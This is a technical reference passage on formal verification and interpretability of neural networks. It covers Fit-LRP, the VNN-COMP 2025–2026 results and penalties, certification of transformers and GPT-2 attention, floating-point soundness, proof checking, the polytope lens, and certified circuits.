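Fit-LRP improves the last step of bound propagation without changing the neurons' bounds. This step minimises or maximises a single affine function, usually over a box. If the allowed inputs form a different shape, the optimum over the box may not be an allowed input. Fit-LRP instead solves a small linear program over the actual shape. If the shape isn't convex, Fit-LRP covers it with several polytopes, solves one program for each, and keeps the worst result.

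One of its tests concerned a spacecraft approaching a dock. The spacecraft's position and velocity each had to lie within an octagon, and the region excluded the dock, so covering the region took four polytopes. The proof required a certain function to be negative throughout the region. For one of the eight velocity limits, the affine bound reached a maximum of 23.1 over the surrounding box, at a corner outside the allowed region. Its maximum over the four polytopes was −0.82, which completed the proof for that limit without splitting.

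These programs take little compute because their only variables are the problem's four inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues report that the method reduced the number of cases 47-fold on their hardest region and the longest verification time 15-fold. With the regions handled separately, it ran 6.1 times as fast on one CPU as α,β-CROWN did on a GPU.

This method would not improve the bound for an unsplit ε-ball, which is already a box. After a split on a first-layer ReLU neuron, the allowed inputs usually no longer form a box. In the running example with neuron 1 off, minimising 0.9 − 0.625x₁ + 0.625x₂ over the actual polytope gives 0.525 instead of 0.4, the same improvement that β-CROWN makes with its multiplier. Yarbrough and colleagues tested Fit-LRP on control systems rather than image classifiers, for which each linear program would have hundreds or thousands of input variables.

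## Which networks can be verified today, and can a certificate be wrong?

Branch and bound can settle every question about a ReLU network if it has enough time. In practice a verifier has a few minutes, and the annual competition for verification software measures what it can settle in that time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven programs in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 in the 2026 edition. Its main track had 3,373 instances, with individual time limits averaging 141 seconds. Teams chose between cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 programs ran on one with a GPU.

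The winner was α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program, shows how much of this takes advanced methods. It uses projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then tries to find a proof with the bound-propagation methods CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting neurons. If neither yields a proof, it stops. It solved 1,551 instances, with 1,007 counterexamples (85% as many as the winner) and 544 proofs (27% as many). Some of the gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

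### What the 94% measures

Results vary between benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, as the next table shows. So we can't treat 94% as the chance that a verifier will succeed on some other network.

| Benchmark | Size of the networks | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 hidden neurons | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 823 |
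| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 hidden neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 92 |
| Malware classification | 0.1 to 1.5 million parameters | 150 | 121 | 29 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
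| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Nearly a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN's share falls only to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

The people who propose a benchmark decide how hard it is. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which is why all 33 of SuperSimple's solutions there are counterexamples. They also used CROWN's bounds to train these networks, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size. The participants then vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and may tune their programs to each one.

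The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but could not settle 77 properties of vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so few neurons may be able to switch between active and inactive. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 instances. No program proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1.

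None of the scored benchmarks appears to use GELU. The overview by Ladner and colleagues lists ReLU, LeakyReLU, sigmoid, sign, softmax and trigonometric functions, among others, but not GELU. A benchmark could still use GELU, because the overview omits several new benchmarks and doesn't name the activation function inside the CIFAR-10 vision transformers. The evidence for GELU still comes from separate experiments, such as those with SLiR, in which the largest network had 5,376 neurons.

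### Training a network to be verifiable

One benchmark consists of hard cases from six convolutional image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained the classifiers with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and a loss computed from interval bounds on the worst case. Before the competition, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

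| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

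Of the 60,000 questions, 4.99% timed out. The timeouts matter most in the first two rows. If every undecided image were robust, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wide network's would be 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 instances from these runs, deliberately favouring slow ones and including 18 that had timed out. With about six minutes for each, α,β-CROWN solved 38. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but did not prove any instance robust.

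The running example shows how training can make a network easier to verify. At ε = 0.4, the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin because both neurons are unstable. Suppose training raised both biases from 0.2 to 0.8 and the constant in the margin from 1.4 to 2.6. Both pre-activations would then range from 0 to 1.6, so both neurons would be on throughout the ball. The margin would equal 1 − 2x₁ there, and the linear program would return its exact minimum, 0.2.

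The new network has the same margin as the old one wherever both of the old neurons were on, but it can no longer bend inside the ball. That does no harm here, but a classifier that needs bends close to its training images to tell them apart loses accuracy when training removes them. The interval loss also sacrifices some accuracy by penalising outputs that the bounds allow but the network never produces.

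Part of the lost accuracy comes from making the network robust, whether or not anyone can prove that it is. Of the two networks that Melis and colleagues trained for ε = 8/255, the one trained to be provably robust had an ordinary accuracy about 20 points lower than the one trained only adversarially, which had already lost some accuracy.

### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, and many use GELU. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. In an attention layer, affine maps turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, gives a score. For each token, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. The attention layer feeds into feed-forward layers of the kind this reference has covered so far.

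Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so a verifier needs an envelope for products. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Two planes are never below the product qk:

k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U,

k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1 there, while the first allows values up to 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane is exact and the second allows values up to 3.

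An earlier transformer verifier always used the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use the fact that the smaller of the two planes equals

first − ReLU(first − second).

This expression is tighter than either plane but not linear. To make it linear, they replace the ReLU with the lower line from its triangle, which has a slope α between 0 and 1. The result is an average of the two planes, with weights 1 − α and α. They can then adjust α for every product in the network by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLU neurons.

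They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. All ten models use ReLU, and the classifiers' normalisation omits the usual division by the standard deviation. The six-layer classifier has, by a rough count, about 9 million weights, excluding its word vectors. For each model, they searched for the largest ball around one word's vector in which the prediction provably stays the same. The adjustable planes gave radii up to 3.6 times those of the earlier verifier on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. The searches also took longer, with the average for the six-layer model rising from 11 to 974 seconds on one of the two datasets.

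These radii don't translate directly into statements about text. Liu and colleagues point out that a ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors of real words. In the safeNLP benchmark, the region to verify is instead the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the rewordings generated for a sentence.

Researchers have also begun to certify parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) bounds the output of a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Ataei proves that finding a head's exact worst case over boxes is NP-hard if the query can vary, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the worst case in polynomial time even though the softmax is still present, so the hardness comes from the products between queries and keys.

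Ataei's method uses conic programming, which extends linear programming to some curved constraints. Its error is at most proportional to the square of the ball's radius, so halving the radius divides this limit by four. The error of a GELU neuron's chord is limited in the same way. On every head of GPT-2 small, his bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

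*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, using sets described by polynomials instead of linear inequalities. CROWN gave better results than interval arithmetic on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so experience with small transformers may not carry over to larger ones. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by NeuralSAT's developers, describes a set representation intended for large GPT models.

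These results are still far from covering the language models that people use. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the largest models with public weights have hundreds of billions. The certificates described above for GPT-2 cover single heads or early attention layers, but a robustness proof would have to bound the scores of possible next tokens after all 12 layers. The results for complete transformers cover only classifiers with up to six layers.

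### Rounding and solver tolerances

A certificate is a mathematical proof, but a computer produces it with rounded numbers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and 64-bit arithmetic about 16, and both round after every operation. The rounding errors can push a lower bound above the true minimum. A program can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

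Few teams in the competition claim that their verifier is sound under floating-point arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, make this claim in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. In the 2026 report they limit it to calculations on a CPU, and that year PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU.

Linear-programming solvers add another source of error. They accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a small tolerance, often about one millionth. We can see the effect in the bound of −0.1 for the running example at ε = 0.4. The proof used z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.25x₁ + 1 and then added 1.25 times the inequality x₁ ≤ 0.4. Suppose the solver returns the multiplier 1.2499 instead. The sum is now

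z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.49996 + 0.0001x₁.

A program that ignores the small leftover term reports m ≥ −0.09996, which is slightly too high. Since x₁ is at most 0.4, the leftover is at most 0.00004, and including it gives −0.1 again. We can correct any approximate multipliers this way if every variable has known limits. Ataei also computes bounds that allow for solver inaccuracy and rounding.

Such errors are usually tiny, so they are mainly a risk for certificates whose minimum margin is close to zero. But a network with very large weights can magnify them, and without a proved limit on the error, we don't know which certificates we can trust.

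Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rules. The input must now lie exactly inside the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions on a CPU. There are three possible results:

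1. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any program that claimed a proof loses points.
2. If the outputs violate it only after allowing for an error of 0.0001, the program gets full points, but nobody else loses any.
3. Otherwise, the program loses points.

In the running example with ε = 0.49996, the smallest margin is 1 − 2ε = 0.00008, so the prediction is stable. Under the second rule, a near miss such as (0.49996, 0) no longer overturns a correct proof. But a program that submits this point as a counterexample still gets full points, as does one that proves the prediction stable.

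### What the error counts reveal

The table lists the penalties in the main track for wrong answers and for missing or invalid counterexamples. Programs that don't appear had none.

| Program | Penalties | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
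| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The counts don't distinguish false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Most of NeuralSAT's and nnenum's penalties come from safeNLP, where either error could explain the totals.

The counts can also include false proofs, because a program loses points for a proof only if someone produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have had better bounds, or a bug may have produced false proofs. We can't tell which from the competition, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. They warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On another benchmark, where several programs found eight counterexamples, ACT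 found one and received seven penalties.

SobolBox can give a correct answer without proving it. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says this method is unsound, but the competition still credited it with 204 proofs. On the image generators it received credit for nine, while no other program had more than eight.

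Two benchmarks address this problem by using questions with known answers. SAT ReLU turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 questions correctly, so formulas with up to 100 variables can be solved in practice despite the worst-case theorem. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties and the only one CORA received came from this benchmark.

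SoundnessBench contributed 60 instances from two new networks. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, most attacks failed to find the benchmark's planted counterexamples. On the 60 instances, SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45, and a program called Vibecheck found 39, so a search can find many of them if it does more than follow the gradient. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, which may have helped it, but the team also received its only penalty there, while NeuralSAT received eight.

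Vibecheck took second place overall, with 3,108 solved instances and no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A program written so quickly, and mostly by AI, is hard to trust on the basis of its source code. Its lack of penalties is encouraging, but this count has the same limitation as the others.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A proof can be almost as easy to check if the verifier records the steps. For the running example at ε = 0.4, branch and bound ended with three cases, and the complete proof fits in a small table. Each row lists the inequalities to add and the multiplier to apply to each one first.

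| Case | Start from | Add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 off | m = 1.4 − z₂ | 1 × (z₂ ≤ 0.625a₂ + 0.375), 0.625 × (a₁ ≤ 0), 1.25 × (x₂ ≥ −0.4) | m ≥ 0.525 |
| Both on | m = 1 − 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 0.4) | m ≥ 0.2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | m = 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 × (a₂ ≤ 0), 2 × (x₂ ≤ 0.4) | m ≥ 0.6 |

A checker has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball, that every inequality is valid in its case, and that the sums are right. The upper line in the first row depends on neuron 2's pre-activation bounds, −0.6 and 1, which need a short proof of their own. All the numbers are fractions, so the checker can calculate without rounding. The checker can also be much shorter than the verifier. If a bug in the verifier produces an invalid proof, a correct checker will reject it.

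For large networks, such a proof can be very long, because branch and bound may end with thousands of cases, each with multipliers for thousands of inequalities. For GELU, the checker also has to confirm that each bounding line stays on the correct side of the GELU curve, which requires more than arithmetic on fractions.

Ladner and colleagues cite 2022 work on proof production by Isac, Barrett and colleagues. Some of the same researchers combined proof production with simplified versions of networks in 2025, and NeuralSAT's developers published a method for generating and checking proofs in 2026. The competition's organisers describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal. The competition does not yet require them, so accepting the 1,982 proofs by α,β-CROWN means trusting its code.

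### The network that actually runs

Even a checked proof applies to the network as a mathematical function computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order of additions, which varies between processors and software libraries. It may also store its weights with fewer digits, or use the tanh formula for GELU when the proof covers the exact one. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their rules, where keeping the software fixed makes verdicts reproducible, but a borderline counterexample could still come out differently on another system.

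*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, shows that a bound on a network's exact output does not necessarily bound the output that the deployed network computes. Every verifier they tested could certify a network that behaved differently once deployed. They built these networks to behave this way, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary networks. The result matters most when the person who supplies a network has a reason to deceive the person who verifies it.

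A certificate for the exact network can also cover the deployed one if we prove a limit on how much their outputs differ. If every logit the deployed network computes is within δ of its exact value, each margin is within 2δ, so a smallest margin above 2δ is enough. In the running example at ε = 0.4, the smallest margin is 0.2, so the certificate holds for any implementation whose logits are off by less than 0.1. The limit has to hold for every input in the ball and every order of operations the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees of this kind take considerably more computation than bounds on the exact output.

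## Do the polytopes explain what a network computes?

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same throughout a ball, but it doesn't explain why the network made that prediction. Some researchers hope polytopes can help explain this. They either use linear regions to describe what a network computes, or use the relaxation polytope to answer questions about individual neurons.

### The exact formula for one region

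*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which multiplies out the matrices for an input's activation pattern and presents the resulting affine function as the explanation. The coefficients show how much each input coordinate raises or lowers each score. OpenBox also lists the region's inequalities, leaving out redundant ones, to explain why the input belongs to that region.

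At the origin of the running example, the margin is 1 − 2x₁, so only x₁ matters. The explanation changes at (0, 0.3), where x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0. Neuron 2 is off there, so the margin is 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ and both inputs matter equally.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with ten hidden neurons that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small greyscale images. They compared it with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. The output of LIME's model often differed from the network's, especially on coats and pullovers, whereas OpenBox's always matches because it uses the network's own formula. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave exactly the same explanation as for the most similar other image, because both images lay in the same region.

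That agreement may not hold in larger networks. In the 60-neuron digit classifier that Xu and colleagues explored, some walks went through more than 10,000 regions in a single ball, so nearly identical images can have different formulas.

An exact formula can also be hard to interpret. For coats and pullovers, the coefficients formed a cluttered picture. When Chu and colleagues trained a network with non-negative and sparse weights, the pictures were clearer and highlighted collars and shoulders. This network's test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the unconstrained network.

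The constrained network beat logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, mostly by finding a better linear classifier, and gained little from dividing up the images. One of its regions contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and that region's classifier was right on 89.4% of them, or about 7,039. Even if this classifier were wrong on all 126 other images, its accuracy on the full training set would be 88.0%, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest more easily, but their figures support only a small part of this explanation.

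### Groups of regions as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes groups of neighbouring regions as the unit of explanation for larger networks, in place of the usual neurons or directions. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. But scaling up all the activations in a layer can change the predicted class, in one case from cougar to cheetah, even though their direction stays the same.

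The regions in this proposal lie in a hidden layer's activation space, and neurons in later layers determine the regions' boundaries. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so they usually apply similar affine functions. Black and colleagues made three predictions based on this view.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that small groups of regions would each have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. To test this, the paper clustered similar activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 and examined the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering by activation pattern alone also produced recognisable themes, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials.

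This is weak evidence that regions are the right unit. The first kind of clustering doesn't use regions, and most of the directions that Black and colleagues extracted by a standard method also had a single meaning. In addition, GPT-2 uses GELU, so its patterns record only which pre-activations are positive and don't mark out regions where the network is affine.

They also predicted more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To estimate the density of boundaries, they counted the neurons whose state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was slightly higher for images of different classes, and the gap grew in later layers. It was not higher in an untrained copy. The difference in the trained network is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 ×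 10⁻⁴⁶).

An average like this doesn't apply to every boundary. In the running example, the predicted class changes between (0, 0) and (0.6, 0), although both neurons stay on. Between (0, 0) and (−0.6, 0), both neurons switch off and the class stays the same.

Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation vector would change the network's classification at scales where region boundaries are dense. This was only partly true. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original vector and zero, but many class changes occurred at larger scales, where boundaries were sparse.

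Black and colleagues are "not sure" whether the benefits of their polytope approach outweigh its drawbacks. Their clustering puts each activation in exactly one group, so it can't describe an image as a combination of features that we could understand separately. They also leave open how to treat attention, which multiplies activations together.

### Soft regions for GELU

For GELU, Black and colleagues refer to Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, who replace the on/off state of a neuron with a probability. We can describe ReLU as choosing a weight t between 0 and 1 that makes ta as large as possible. The best choice is t = 1 if a is positive and t = 0 if a is negative, and the output is ta. Balestriero and Baraniuk add the entropy of t, which is largest at t = ½, and maximise

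ta − t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the sigmoid function. The output ta is then the sigmoid gated linear unit, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Changing the relative weight of ta and the entropy gives swish, a family of functions that ranges from the line a/2 to ReLU.

They point out that other penalties give other activation functions. For GELU, we can replace the entropy with φ(Φ⁻¹(t)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The derivative is then a − Φ⁻¹(t), so the best weight is t = Φ(a) and the output is aΦ(a), which is GELU.

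At the origin of the running example, both pre-activations are 0.2, so each GELU neuron is "on" with weight Φ(0.2), or about 0.58. Multiplying the two neurons' weights gives each activation pattern a share:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Share | ReLU formula at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.336 | 1 |
| on | off | 0.244 | 1.2 |
| off | on | 0.244 | 1.2 |
| off | off | 0.177 | 1.4 |

The weighted average of the last column is 1.17, which is the GELU network's margin.

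However, we can't read the averaged formula the way we read OpenBox's, because the averaging weights change with the input. With the weights fixed at their values for the origin, the average is about 1.168 − 1.159x₁, but the true slope of the margin in the x₁ direction is about −1.315.

Soft regions also can't replace envelopes in a proof, because the averaged formula is exact at one input and gives no bound anywhere else. The proof needs bounds that hold throughout the ball, which an envelope provides even though it is inexact.

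### How much of the structure is noise?

Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show what a network has learned. Their number is not very informative either, because Hanin and Rolnick found that after training it was still close to the number expected for random weights. Black and colleagues partly answer this objection with an untrained copy of InceptionV1, which lacked the trained network's higher density of region boundaries between classes. They don't report a similar comparison for their clusters.

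The online essay *On polytopes* argues, in a related objection, that the fine structure of the regions is mostly noise. Suppose we approximate a sine curve by choosing points on it at random and joining them with straight lines. The length of any one line depends on where the points happened to fall. But a good approximation needs more points where the curve bends sharply, so the average density of points reflects how much the curve bends. By the same argument, the shape of a single region means little, but the density of region boundaries is a rough measure of how much the network's function curves.

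The density of polytopes can be informative. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* reports that the boundaries between polytopes crowd around the training inputs early in training, then thin out there and gather between the classes. Both findings concern averages over many polytopes.

Some readers objected in the comments that the mathematics of piecewise linear functions may well be useful, since ReLU networks are piecewise linear. One suggested recording how much the slope changes at each boundary as well as where the boundary lies.

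Boundary counts don't show how much each neuron affects the output. If we add a neuron ReLU(x₂) to the running example and subtract 0.001 times its output from the margin, the new boundary splits two of the four regions, but the margin changes by at most 0.0006 at ε = 0.6. A boundary count still gives this neuron as much weight as each of the other two.

The essay's author replied that density already stands in for the second derivative, and that ReLU is an incidental choice in machine learning. GELU networks support the second point because they have curvature but no linear regions.

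For large networks, the evidence so far favours the essay's view. The best result for the polytope lens is the higher density between classes, but this is an average of the kind the essay accepts, and curvature could explain it. OpenBox shows that a single region can describe almost all of the data in a tiny network, but in that case the network is close to an ordinary linear classifier. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours, which hints at finer structure, but nobody has explained this. A stronger case for regions would need an experiment showing that they predict something about the network that curvature and raw activations do not.

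### Asking the relaxation polytope about a neuron

We can use the relaxation polytope to study neurons without assuming that regions have meaning. Minimising and maximising a neuron's value over the polytope, as we did to get pre-activation bounds, gives lower and upper limits on that value over the ball.

We can also ask how far a score can move if a neuron is held fixed, which can mean two things. Suppose we hold neuron 2's output at 0 in the ReLU version of the running example at ε = 0.4.

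One option is to set neuron 2's output to 0, whatever its pre-activation is. We delete the neuron's envelope from the linear program and add the constraint z₂ = 0. The margin becomes 1.4 − z₁, which ranges from 0.4 to 1.4 because z₁ ranges from 0 to 1. The program returns exactly this range. The true minimum margin without the change is 0.2, so removing neuron 2 raises the minimum by 0.2.

The other option is to keep the envelope and add z₂ = 0 as a constraint. This doesn't change the network but restricts the inputs to those where neuron 2 is off, as branch and bound does when it splits a neuron. The linear program's bound is 0.525 and the true minimum is 0.6, the same as in the branch-and-bound case with neuron 1 off.

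Overwriting a neuron shows what it contributes, while the added constraint describes the inputs on which it behaves in a certain way. In both cases, the bounds hold for every input considered, which testing a sample of inputs can't guarantee.

### "Frame", "Spine" and "Belt"

*Demo 2*, a demonstration of a small GELU digit classifier on Khalfin's website, suggests using the polytope this way, with objectives that probe individual neurons. It describes the three neurons in the first hidden layer as detectors for a "Frame", a "Spine" and a "Belt". According to the page, the network recognises a 0 by its strong frame and its empty centre and middle, and the polytope formally verifies these properties. The page gives no linear program or bound for any neuron to support that claim.

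We could prove part of this explanation, such as the claim that Spine lowers the score for 0. Spine affects this score through the three neurons of the second layer. For each neuron, we multiply the weight from Spine to the neuron, the slope of GELU at the neuron's pre-activation, and the weight from the neuron to the score for 0. The sum of the three products is the rate at which the score changes as Spine's output rises, with Frame and Belt held fixed.

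The weights alone don't determine the sign of this sum, because GELU's slope depends on its input and is negative when that input is below about −0.75. But pre-activation bounds limit each slope, and therefore the sum. If the sum's largest possible value is negative, a small increase in Spine's output lowers the score for 0 everywhere in the ball.

Such a proof doesn't depend on what we call the neuron. To test whether the name is accurate, we first need a mathematical definition of a spine, such as a central column in which all seven pixels have a brightness of at least 0.8. The neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the 49 pixels, so we can calculate its exact minimum over all images with a spine and check whether it exceeds some threshold. We would also have to check that the pre-activation stays below the threshold for images without a spine, because the neuron might detect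 other things too.

Even if both checks succeeded, they would prove only that the neuron matches our definition of a spine. A linear program can't determine whether that definition captures what people mean by the word. Each ball in the demonstration has ε = 0.01, so it covers only near-copies of one image, while the neuron's name is a claim about digits in general.

There is also reason to think the names are too simple. All the information the network uses to classify an image passes through these three neurons, so each must help to distinguish all ten digits. Black and colleagues cite a study of BERT in which the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron suggested one simple concept, although the neuron encoded something more complex.

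### Certified explanations and circuits

Some explanations are precise enough for a verifier to prove. One kind names a set of inputs that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning that as long as those inputs keep their values, the others can vary anywhere in the ball without changing the class. In the running example at ε = 0.6, x₁ is sufficient because the margin stays at or above 0.6 for every x₂ in the ball when x₁ = 0. Fixing x₂ = 0 is not sufficient, since the margin still falls to −0.2 at x₁ = 0.6.

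Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea inside the network. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces the network's behaviour when constants replace everything outside it. Most methods check this on sample inputs, but Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's scores to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's over entire balls.

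Neuron 1 of the running example shows why this is stricter. If we treat neuron 1 as a circuit and replace neuron 2's output with 0, the margin rises by z₂. At the origin the change is 0.2, so the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.25. But across the whole ball the change can reach 0.2 + 2ε, so the circuit passes there only if ε is at most 0.025.

To certify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join it to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their scores. Bounding each score separately would give a looser bound on the difference, as it does when comparing the scores of two classes.

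Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, making a removal permanent only if it passes verification. They compared it with a version that checks sampled inputs, on small image classifiers like those in the verification competition. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet is a real-world dataset often used in verification studies of explanations.

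| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, but the algorithm guarantees this. It is more informative that most sampled circuits failed and that robustness required only about one to three extra components. Finding a certified circuit took longer than sampling, which found a circuit in less than a second.

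Replacing the rest of the network with zeros is also somewhat arbitrary, because those neurons may never all be zero at once. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any values they reach on inputs in a chosen region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average values passed this test. Circuits certified to pass it were about the same size, but each took about 90 minutes to find on CIFAR-10.

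A certified circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a network computes x + y − y, with one component for each term. The x component is enough by itself, but removing only one of the y components makes the result wrong, so an algorithm that tries single removals may keep both. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions on the allowed inputs and replacement values that guarantee this property.

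These certificates establish which components are enough to reproduce the scores, but people still have to work out what the components represent. Hadad and colleagues identify the verifier as the main obstacle to certifying larger models. Even the GPT-2 certificates in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* cover only attention in the early layers.
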